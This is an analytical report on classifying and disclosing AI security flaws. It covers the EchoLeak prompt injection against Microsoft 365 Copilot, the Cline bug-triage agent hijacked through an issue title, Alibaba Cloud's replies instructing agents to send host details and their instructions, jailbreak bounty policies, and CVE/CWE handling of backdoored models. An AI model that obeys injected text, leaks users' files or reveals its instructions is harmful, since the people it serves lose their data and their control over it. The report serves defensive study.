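| Abuse (2024) | The assistant's normal work served an outsider | The email gave instructions, not false information | Limit what the assistant can do after reading outside text |

The attack did involve evasion in the strict sense, but of Microsoft's classifier, which misclassified a malicious email as harmless. A better classifier would help, but an attacker can word the same instruction in countless ways and needs only one of them to work.

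Treating malicious text as data poisoning works better for a company's reference library than for a mailbox, because the company can decide who adds documents to the library, while a mailbox is meant to receive messages from strangers.

The term "privacy attack" describes the loss correctly but could lead an engineer to choose the wrong defenses. Differential privacy, for instance, protects training data but not a confidential file that an assistant has just opened. NIST (2025) avoids this problem in the current edition of its taxonomy by extending its category of privacy compromises to include information a model can access while it is running. One code, NISTAML.039, covers attacks that make a system leak private information from connected resources, and EchoLeak fits it almost perfectly.

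The 2024 idea of abuse is the most useful to developers because it focuses on what the assistant can do and for whom. Its wording fits EchoLeak less well, because NIST had in mind incorrect information in a "legitimate but compromised" source, whereas the EchoLeak email didn't need to contain a false statement and nobody had broken into the mailbox. The current labels, indirect prompt injection for the technique and privacy compromise for the result, describe the case more exactly, but neither identifies what a developer should repair.

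### The comparison with SQL injection

Government bodies have given different accounts of the flaw itself. NIST, as mentioned earlier, compares it to the flaw behind SQL injection.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website asks visitors for their name and inserts it into a command such as "find the orders placed by ___". A visitor who types a name followed by another command may get the database to run both. The website can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the name separately. The database interprets the command before it processes the name, so it treats anything the visitor types as a name, even text that looks like a command.

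On 8 December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He warns against comparing the two because the comparison encourages people to expect a similar remedy. A database handles commands and data differently, so an engineer can enforce the separation, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction, the model has no equivalent of the placeholder in a database query that would mark the CV as data. He concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection.

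David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. An office clerk with keys to every filing cabinet would be a confused deputy if they followed a letter's instructions to post a file to a stranger. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose request it is carrying out. But David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" because it can't reliably tell whose request it is reading.

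The two comparisons suggest different fixes. Someone who sees an injection flaw will try to stop outside text from acting as a command, and may consider the problem solved once a filter or a specially trained model seems to do this. Treating the model as a confused deputy means assuming that it will sometimes follow the wrong person's instructions, and restricting what it can do when that happens. David C recommends ordinary software controls that don't depend on the model's judgement, and monitoring for failed attempts. David C also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

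EchoLeak would have failed under this rule, because a stranger has no right to read an employee's files and Copilot would have lost that right once it read the stranger's email. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Aim's researchers made much the same point, saying that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. But a strict version of the rule would also stop Copilot from comparing a customer's email with the company's own price list, which an employee may well want it to do.

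In practice, NIST and the NCSC disagree less than their comparisons suggest. NIST warns that current defences don't offer full protection, and it doesn't promise a remedy like the parameterised query. It suggests that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model processes untrusted text. For example, they could use several models with different permissions. NIST also cites a theoretical finding that if a model has any chance of behaving in some unwanted way, there is a prompt that will trigger that behaviour.

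Whether the lack of separation between data and instructions is a design choice or inherent to language models remains in dispute. NIST's wording, that applications do not provide data and instructions in separate channels, leaves room for a future design that does. David C sees attempts to train models to favour instructions over data as adding a distinction that the technology lacks. For the models that companies use now, the NCSC's comparison is the safer basis for design. SQL injection took more than a decade of data leaks to bring under control even though a complete remedy existed, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches.

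### What the record names and what the patch removed

The CVE record, as reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as the vulnerable product. It gives no version number, because Microsoft runs the service itself, and it doesn't mention the underlying language model. Leaving out the model is reasonable if the fault lies in giving a model access to private files, outside email and a way to send data out together, but it makes the record less helpful to another company that has built a similar assistant on the same model.

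The severity scores depend partly on what counts as part of the product. Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 and the National Vulnerability Database at 7.5. Both recorded a high loss of confidentiality, but Microsoft added a low loss of integrity and marked the "scope" as changed, meaning that the flaw harmed something beyond the component that contained it. Microsoft's choice of scope is right if Copilot and the employee's files are separate components, and the database's is right if they are all one product. Changing only the scope would raise the database's score to 8.6, while adding only the loss of integrity would raise it to 8.2. The database recorded no loss of integrity, although a case like this meets the Senate definition most easily as a failure of the assistant's integrity.

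The record's weakness type also implies a position, probably unintended, in the dispute over SQL injection. The type was originally command injection (CWE-77) but changed in February 2026 to a broader type of injection (CWE-74), according to the change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The full name of CWE-74 refers to the improper neutralization of "special elements", such as the quotation mark that can end a name and begin a command in SQL. An email in plain English has no such characters to neutralize. MITRE's list has a separate entry for confused deputies (CWE-441), which the record doesn't use.

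Microsoft's patch appears to have closed some attack routes without removing the underlying weakness. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip certain links and images from outside content, as well as reported options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. These measures make it harder for instructions to get in or for data to get out, but they don't enable the model to tell an instruction from a document.

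Later discoveries are consistent with this. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the firm Capsule Security showed that attackers could extract company data from Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce through public forms. In August, Microsoft patched another leak, in Copilot itself, which researchers at Varonis had found. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how the injected prompt arrived in a specially made web address. These attacks suggest that adding a new record for each route could go on indefinitely, though they don't show that the 2025 patch failed at its own task, because they used different routes from EchoLeak.

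The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* places prompt injection flaws in a "grey zone" because they are more like emergent model behaviour than bugs in code. It adds that a stolen access key does the same damage however the thief obtained it.

### An agent that sorted bug reports

An agent can do more harm than an assistant that only answers questions, because it can act. On 21 December 2025, Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, set up an automatic helper running on Anthropic's Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub. Any GitHub user could file a report, and the helper could run commands on the machine where it worked, so an instruction in a report's title could become a command. The helper had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the nightly release process, which gave an attacker a path to the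 publishing credentials.

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that the security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and that Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the helper within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but someone deleted the wrong one and left an exposed publishing token active. On 17 February an unknown person used the token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The altered version was available for about eight hours.

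LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports that it was downloaded about 4,000 times. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data, and says that OpenClaw is a legitimate program that posed no security risk. That last claim seems generous, since the program gave an AI agent wide access to computers whose owners had not asked for it. It is not certain how the intruder got the token. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the intruder "reportedly" used prompt injection, and Khan had tested the attack only on a copy of the project.

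If the reports are right, the main victims of the Cline attack never used the agent that the attacker manipulated. Cline ran the sorting agent for its own convenience, and its customers received the unwanted program. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the person who asked Copilot a question stood to lose the data. NIST would class the outcome of the Cline attack mainly as a loss of integrity, and the token theft that led to it as a privacy compromise.

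Cline's remedies follow the confused-deputy view. Cline says any future automation of this kind will be able to read but not run commands, and it has replaced its long-lived publishing token with a system that ties each release to a particular version of the code. Neither change makes Claude better at recognising a hostile bug report. Cline concluded that giving the helper command access had amounted to giving it to every GitHub user, which is another way of stating Willison and Bista's rule.

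### Instructions from the user's own supplier

In both of these cases the attacker was plainly an outsider. But in early December 2026, a developer in China found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was answering some ordinary requests with instructions for the AI agent that had made them. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the instructions were to send back the computer's login name and internet address, the agent's name and model, its current task and the instructions it was working under. The developer sent nothing back, and there is no evidence that any agent did.

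Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent such replies and called them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It used "abuse" in a third sense, to mean excessive use of its service. The company said the customer had made too many requests, but the developer found that a single request could produce the same reply. Alibaba Cloud said it would no longer send countermeasures in the form of prompts.

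This was indirect prompt injection, but it doesn't fit the official definitions neatly. The source was legitimate and nobody had compromised it, so NIST's 2024 description of abuse doesn't apply. Alibaba Cloud neither developed nor used the customer's agent, so it would be a third party on most readings of the Senate bills. But the customer had chosen to connect the agent to Alibaba Cloud, and the agent was supposed to read the company's replies. The best argument that Alibaba Cloud acted without authorization is that permission to answer a request doesn't include permission to give the agent a new task.

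Checking only where the text came from would have missed the problem. The developer confirmed that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, which showed that the reply was genuine but not that an agent should follow its instructions.

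## Jailbreaks and the dispute over whether misuse is a security vulnerability

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot usually has an account and may ask it anything, but wants output that the developer has restricted. They can often get that output without accessing anyone else's files. NIST classifies this as an attack, under "misuse enablement". A company that receives a jailbreak report has to decide whether the jailbreak is a security vulnerability and whether to pay the person who found it.

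Many software companies publish a disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a flaw and what they may do while looking for one. A bug bounty programme also pays for valid reports. Both usually list which kinds of flaw are in scope. These lists are good evidence of what companies count as a vulnerability, although a company may exclude a real problem because its staff couldn't handle the reports.

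### What 264 companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that sell AI products, drawn from lists by the market research firm Gartner. They searched company websites, bounty platforms and standard contact files for each company's policy and found 168, of which 48 mentioned AI flaws. They then sorted the relevant passages by topic. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

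Thirty-six per cent of the companies offered no way to report a flaw, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often the policies put some of these flaws in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
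| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The figure for jailbreaks represents three of eleven companies. The other 253 didn't mention jailbreaks, but they wouldn't necessarily reject a report of one. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no rules on AI flaws but had fixed one that let a prompt injection run code on a user's machine.

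In the study, companies were most likely to accept a flaw when their policy defined it by the security violation, such as access to another customer's data, and least likely when the policy defined it by what the model had said. Eight companies excluded some AI flaws because they had no demonstrable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because the problem was hard to reproduce. Four cited low risk, and two said they couldn't fix the problem directly.

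Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" companies explained how to report AI flaws, though eight only offered a separate channel without rewards. Another 115 did not mention AI, and 103 either had no reporting channel or refused AI reports. The researchers also found that toxic, discriminatory or false content accounted for 41 per cent of publicly reported AI incidents, but only 5 per cent of the companies accepted reports about it. That gap may be exaggerated, because the incident database relies heavily on the press, which is more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a quiet theft of data.

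### The largest companies' rules

Google has given the fullest explanation for excluding jailbreaks from bug bounties. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) says that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact on users hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but its staff can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so preventing them all may be impossible. Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks instead.

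Google's staff also have trouble confirming AI reports. Brown and Jaycox note that when an attack fails in testing, the report may be wrong, or the behaviour may simply occur about once in a hundred attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With p = 0.01, someone who tries 20 times has an 18 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need 299 attempts for a 95 per cent chance.

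In October 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a separate bug bounty programme. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) directs people with concerns about content to the feedback button inside each product, which records details such as the model version. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems are out of scope, but attacks that change a victim's account or leak their data are in scope. Some prompt injections therefore still qualify. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends only content violations elsewhere.

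In March 2026, OpenAI launched a programme for safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities, but it doesn't generally accept jailbreaks there either (OpenAI, 2026). The programme pays for reports of third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and of ways to evade an account ban. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to harm and have a distinct fix. OpenAI does accept jailbreaks in private campaigns on particular dangers. In OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), researchers had to find a single prompt that made ChatGPT's agent answer all ten questions in a biological and chemical safety set.

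Anthropic separates the two kinds of report most clearly. The May 2026 rules of its ordinary bounty exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and give a different email address for reporting them. But its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of prompts. To qualify, the jailbreak must draw out detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions that Anthropic shares with participants. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard it had not yet released. It ran a similar test the next year, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

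Piao and colleagues classed Microsoft and Google among the nine companies that most actively supported AI reports. Microsoft had a separate severity table for AI flaws and had revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the sample, mainly to adjust its criteria and rewards.

Paying only for universal jailbreaks avoids some of Google's difficulties. Staff can test submissions against a fixed set of questions, and one broad technique is easier to count than many rewordings. The sums are still small compared with the rewards for conventional flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings. Researchers can also earn money for jailbreaks outside the companies' own programmes. According to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*,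 the security firm Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models.

### Permission to use a system

Those who deny that a jailbreak is a vulnerability can point out that the user had permission to query the model and received the answer in their own session. Nobody else lost data, and the service kept running. The answer may also be available elsewhere. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude harmful uses that are "already possible with other tools". Google's earlier criteria for AI reports contained the same exclusion (Google, 2023). Piao and colleagues compare AI companies with the makers of spell-checkers, whom nobody expects to stop their products from correcting an abusive letter.

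The opposing argument is that permission to use a system doesn't extend to everything in it. If a bank customer can log in to their own account and read a stranger's statement, the bank has an access control flaw. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests, or uses a classifier to block them, has also limited what its customers may do, and a jailbreak bypasses that limit. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers behaviour that lets someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy", and a published ban on weapons instructions is arguably an explicit one.

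The comparison with access control is imperfect because a bank can state exactly which account may read which file. An AI developer has to sort requests that are too varied to list, and may deliberately block some that it considers harmless. Anthropic, for example, says the classifiers on its Fable 5 model block a "safety margin" of cybersecurity requests, including many harmless ones that it would prefer to allow. A programmer who gets one of these harmless requests past the classifiers has bypassed a control without obtaining anything Anthropic wanted to withhold.

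The argument that the answer is available elsewhere is mainly about a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It rates how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today, even though the control has still failed.

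The harm from a jailbreak can also extend beyond the user's "own session". If a model helps someone write malicious software, the victims are the people whose computers the software infects. The US government has treated at least one jailbreak as a matter of national security. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls, and that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks it in over 99 per cent of cases. This shows that a jailbreak can matter a great deal, but not that it is a vulnerability in the technical sense, since governments also control the export of machine tools that have no defects.

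Companies also disagree about how to treat a jailbreak that has no fix. OpenAI told researchers that problems with a model's content don't suit a bug bounty because they are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. On Anthropic's draft scale, the lack of a near-term fix is a reason to rate a jailbreak as more severe. OpenAI's position makes sense for deciding whom to pay, because a bounty is supposed to lead to a repair, but Anthropic's is better for judging how dangerous a system is.

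### Three examples

Whether a company should act on a jailbreak report depends on what the bypassed control was for. If a user gets a chatbot to write a forbidden rude joke, the company can reasonably ignore the report, because the only reason to call this a vulnerability is that it breaks a rule. But the same technique may also produce expert guidance on making a pathogen more dangerous, in which case the user has defeated a control that protects other people. A policy that excludes all jailbreaks is therefore too broad, as the companies implicitly acknowledge by running private campaigns on biological dangers.

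In another case, a stranger sends an office worker a document containing a jailbreak. The worker's assistant reads it, drops its restrictions and forwards private files, much as in EchoLeak. Almost none of the arguments against calling a jailbreak a security vulnerability apply here, because the stranger had permission to send a document but not to direct the worker's assistant, and someone else's data has leaked. Google and OpenAI both pay for reports of such attacks, although OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time. That threshold makes reports easier to check, but it could exclude serious attacks. If an attack works one time in ten and the attacker sends it to 1,000 people whose assistants read it, it will succeed against about 100 of them.

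The last example concerns an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Suppose the licence permits changes, and someone trains their own copy until it no longer refuses harmful requests. The result may be as dangerous as the pathogen example, or more so, because the developer can't monitor the copy or take it back. But the person had permission to change the model and affected only their own system, so it is hard to identify anyone whose security they have broken. The danger comes from the developer's decision to publish a model with those abilities, which is a question of safety. If the person then passed off the altered copy as the original, anyone who downloaded it would have a security problem, as with PoisonGPT.

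### Whether a user is a third party

Under the definition in S. 5061, Warner's 2026 bill, a vulnerability must be a weakness that a third party could exploit without authorization to subvert a system's security. Clause (E) of the definition includes attacks on safety, alignment and access control mechanisms among its examples. The main words apply to the three cases as follows, assuming "third party" means anyone except those who develop or run the system.

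| | Forbidden text | Document | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a third party exploit the weakness? | Yes | Yes | No, the person runs their own copy |
| Without authorization? | Yes, if the developer's rules forbid it | Yes | No, the licence permits changes |
| Does it subvert integrity? | Yes, judging by clause (E) | Yes | Arguably, but with permission |
| Vulnerability under the bill? | Probably | Yes | No |

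The first column depends on that reading of "third party". On the narrower reading, which matches NIST's use of the phrase, a user who jailbreaks a chatbot for their own purposes is not a third party.

The broader reading is more convincing. If no user could be a third party, the definition would not clearly cover a customer who used a valid account to read another customer's conversations, which is an ordinary security flaw. Clause (E) also supports the broader reading, because the people who try to get round a model's safety training are mostly its users. Under a narrow reading, that clause would cover little beyond attacks through documents and other outside sources.

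The test is also whether a third party *could* exploit the weakness, and an outsider can usually become a user of a public chatbot by opening an account. If an assistant reads email, a stranger may also be able to send it text that works much like the user's own prompt. The user's status therefore matters most for a closed system with a fixed group of users and no outside text, such as a chatbot that a company runs only for its own staff.

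An attack listed in clause (E) must still meet the rest of the definition. Removing an open-weight model's safeguards fits the clause almost perfectly, but that case falls outside the definition because the developer authorized the changes. If the licence had forbidden removing safeguards, the person would have acted without authorization, even though the model and the danger would be the same.

The clause also doesn't distinguish serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. The U.S. Senate bill applies its "materially" test only to security and safety incidents, not to vulnerabilities. The rude joke could therefore reveal a vulnerability without causing an incident. A new jailbreak for pathogen guidance could be both a security incident and a safety incident, because it makes the system easier to manipulate and endangers human life. The bill directs NIST to report the two kinds separately, but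 it doesn't specify how to handle an event that is both.

### Reporting safety and security flaws together

Longpre and colleagues would let people report a problem without first deciding whether it concerns safety or security. They build on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others, and use "flaw" in almost the same broad, policy-based sense as Ross's June 2026 amendment. The forbidden text and the malicious document would both clearly count as flaws. The altered open-weight model might too, depending on whose policy applies.

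The researchers compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that the systems accepted reports of different problems and required different information, with between 7 and 53 fields. Developers seldom shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw might affect several companies' models. Some researchers didn't know where to report a jailbreak, and many people posted theirs on social media.

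Their remedy, FLARE-AI, is an online form that accepts reports of any flaw. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Submitting such material may be illegal even as evidence, so the form directs people who have it to the appropriate authorities instead. The answers determine the later questions and the suggested recipients. A person can then send one report to several developers, incident databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC. Mark Jaycox, who helped explain Google's exclusion of jailbreaks in 2024, co-wrote the paper.

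One objection is that "flaw" is too vague. For example, the paper defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and distinguishes them only by which profession commonly uses each word. A hospital choosing an assistant needs to know whether a stranger could take control of it, which is a different question from whether a doctor could make it swear. FLARE-AI's opening question about bad intent doesn't separate these flaws well, because someone with bad intent could use either. Asking whether anyone other than the user can trigger the flaw would separate them better. The objection is therefore less to using the same form for all reports than to keeping the same label on them after somebody has sorted them.

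Volume is a more practical problem. Bounty programmes were already struggling in 2026 with poorly researched, AI-generated reports. GitHub split its programme into public and private schemes after a flood of them (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*), and Google froze its bounty for open-source software (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*). Adding every reworded jailbreak would make this worse, especially if a form sent each bad report to ten organisations. But a single good report of a jailbreak that works on many models could save ten companies from discovering it separately. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether their form improves the number of reports or the speed of handling them.

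A policy-based definition also lets the developer decide which outputs count as flaws. If the developer's policy forbids criticism of a government, a prompt that gets the model to criticise that government reveals a "flaw", while a prompt that gets it to give dangerous advice may not if the policy permits that advice. Longpre and colleagues accept that defining a reportable flaw involves value judgements that others may dispute. Conventional security has less of this problem, because companies broadly agree that strangers shouldn't read private files. AI developers disagree even about which information a model should keep secret. Anthropic doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing its standing instructions, which it publishes anyway, while OpenAI pays for reports of models that reveal proprietary information about their reasoning.

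Outsiders can't easily check these judgements when the reports are secret. In its ordinary bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find, once it has agreed the timing, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Participants in its jailbreak programme, however, must sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed the problem. Caution is reasonable because a published technique for obtaining biological weapons information could do harm long before every developer had blocked it. But a participant whose technique also worked on a competitor's model would need Anthropic's permission to warn that competitor.

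## Recording AI weaknesses in the public vulnerability registers

Once a company accepts that a flaw is real, people outside the company need a way to refer to it and find out whether it affects them. For ordinary software, the CVE list gives the flaw a number, CWE names the type of mistake, and a severity score helps users decide how quickly to act. This system works fairly well for AI applications but poorly for the models inside them.

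### What a CVE record requires

More than 530 organisations can issue CVE identifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Many are software makers that issue them for their own products. Under CVE Program rules in effect since 25 August 2026, a record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, and link to a public source about it. The flaw must have a security effect, such as giving an attacker more access, but it doesn't need to have a fix.

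The organisation best placed to cover the product, usually its maker, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that organisation refuses or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether there is a vulnerability and can have someone else assign the identifier.

The rules mention AI only once, to forbid assigners from deciding a case solely on the type of technology. Two general rules matter more. Under one, bypassing "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Padding spam with innocent words to get it past a filter would therefore not usually qualify for a record, and neither would getting a jailbreak past a classifier. The Proofpoint record is easier to justify because the filter also exposed its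 scores.

The other rule concerns products that are vulnerable because of something they rely on. If the underlying technology can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier; otherwise, all the products share one. For prompt injection, the outcome depends on what "secure" means. If it means that the model never follows instructions in an outsider's text, no current product qualifies, and a single identifier should cover them all. If it means limiting the damage when the model does follow them, each product that fails to do so should have its own. In practice, assigners give each product a separate identifier, which the rules also recommend when an assigner is unsure.

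The CVE Program has found it difficult to give more specific guidance. Its AI working group asked members which cases deserved an identifier and got "surprisingly mixed results", according to minutes from January 2025 (CVE Program, 2025). The group published a blog post on 18 February, and by October it had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and model files that can run hidden code (CVE Program, 2025). It thought most problems arose in applications, not in the models themselves (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025).

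The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also publishes AI models, takes a firmer position. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts, poisoned training data and data leakage look like vulnerabilities but don't fit the CVE definition. That seems too strict, because the definition also covers behaviour that violates an implicit security policy, and people who download a model can reasonably expect it not to contain a backdoor.

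Company policy also affects which flaws receive identifiers. OpenAI (2025) assigns identifiers for its own products but excludes jailbreaks and generally doesn't reserve identifiers for problems on its servers. Microsoft gave EchoLeak an identifier even though that flaw was on Microsoft's own servers. Under OpenAI's policy, the same flaw in ChatGPT might not have received an identifier unless someone made it public and the supervising organisation intervened.

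### The AI entries in CWE

A CWE entry doesn't need to name a product or vendor, so it can cover a problem that affects nearly every classifier, such as the one in CERT/CC's 2020 notice. In April 2026, CWE added an index called *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. Four of its 17 entries are specific to AI, and the other 13 are ordinary software weaknesses that often occur in AI products, such as a missing permission check.

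| Entry | Weakness | Closest of the four categories |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A recognition system doesn't properly detect or handle inputs altered to mislead it | Evasion |
| CWE-1426 | An application doesn't properly check a generative model's output against its security, content or privacy policy | Parts of privacy and abuse |
| CWE-1427 | An application builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell outside text from the developer's instructions | Abuse through prompt injection |
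| CWE-1434 | An application runs a generative model with settings that produce too many errors | None, since no attacker is necessary |

Of these attacks, only evasion has a closely matching CWE entry; data poisoning, membership inference and model extraction have none. An application that prints a memorised phone number might come under CWE-1426, but the recorded weakness would be the missing output check, not the model's memorisation of the number.

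CWE's maintainers acknowledge in the index that they still find it difficult to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses those attacks exploit. An entry for "data poisoning", for example, would describe an attack that can exploit any of several weaknesses. The maintainers also note that many reported AI vulnerabilities result from ordinary software mistakes. CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* therefore advises people to consider whether a flaw is unique to AI before choosing an entry.

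CWE's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0 of the list on 28 October, with 956 weaknesses. Entries can now refer to stages in an AI system's life and record overlaps with other entries. This should help with a weakness that begins in training but becomes visible only when someone uses the model.

CWE-1427 is narrower than its subject suggests. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), reproduces a warning that indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks may have a different root cause. That may be why EchoLeak's record lists the flaw under a more general type of injection.

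CIRCL lists 32 CVE records under CWE-1427. One is for a flaw in IBM i, an operating system, that lets a logged-in user run code with administrator rights. Its description has nothing to do with language models, so somebody probably chose the wrong CWE entry. *CWE 1426*, a page on an independent site, lists only three records under that number, and the title of one describes chat software that leaks whether members have read messages.

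### Severity scores

Most CVE records have a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, an assigner rates the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as none (0), low (0.22) or high (0.56). For a flaw whose effects stay within one component, the score is

$$6.42\,\big[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\big] + 8.22 \times V \times K \times P \times U$$

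rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. If there is no loss at all, the score is simply 0. The last four factors represent how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to do something.

A record from November 2026 concerns Kiro Web, an Amazon service for programming with AI agents. An outsider could run commands in a customer's workspace if an agent repeated specially written text. Amazon rated all three losses as high. The attacker could work over the internet (0.85), with low complexity (0.77) and no account (0.85), but needed some action by the user (0.62):

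$$6.42\,(1-0.44^3) + 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.62 \approx 5.87 + 2.84 = 8.71$$

This rounds up to 8.8. The same flaw scores 7.5 under CVSS 4.0, which has a separate field for conditions the attack depends on. Amazon marked such conditions as present, probably because the attack worked only with certain models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Neither version has a field for how often an attack succeeds, although a language model may follow the same instructions on one attempt but not on the next.

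*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes software that ranks the possible attacks on an AI system. The owner answers questions about how the system works, what a particular attacker could reach and how much each kind of failure would matter. The software combines these answers with success rates from published experiments on similar systems. The researchers tried it on six applications, including an email security system, and reported that the results agreed closely with expert judgement.

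CERT/CC's researchers had difficulty scoring an algorithm without knowing what people would use it for. FRAME avoids this difficulty, but its scores can't go into a public register because every owner would get a different one. Success rates from laboratory experiments may also be a poor guide to what a real attacker would achieve.

### A missing permission check and a poisoned model

Suppose a program that summarises sales calls lets any logged-in user read other people's conversations by changing a number in the web address. The program's use of AI makes no difference to how this flaw is recorded or fixed, and the record is easy to write. It lists the program, the lost property (confidentiality) and the weakness (CWE-862, missing authorization). The attacker needs an account (0.62) but no help from anyone else (0.85), so the score is 3.60 + 2.84 = 6.44, which rounds up to 6.5. The maker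 lists versions 3.0 to 3.4 as affected and adds the check in version 3.5. A customer can check their version, install the new one and repeat the request to confirm that it fails.

Suppose a researcher finds a backdoor in a free base model that hundreds of companies have trained further and built into their products. The backdoor makes the model do what the attacker wants when a document contains a certain phrase.

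A backdoored model may or may not get an identifier. The model's publisher normally has the first chance to assign one, and may itself have planted the backdoor. The rules allow assigners to count a product "modified to become malicious" as a vulnerability but don't require it. That wording fits tampering with a finished model better than poisoning its training data. The AI index has no suitable weakness. The nearest entry in the wider list is probably CWE-506, embedded malicious code, although a backdoor in a model is a pattern in its parameters, not a piece of code.

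The severity depends on the product. In a program that only drafts letters, the backdoor might cause only a low loss of integrity, which would score 4.3. In an agent that can run commands, the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability could all be high, which would score 8.8. Both scores are for an attack in which the attacker needs no account and a user has to open the document.

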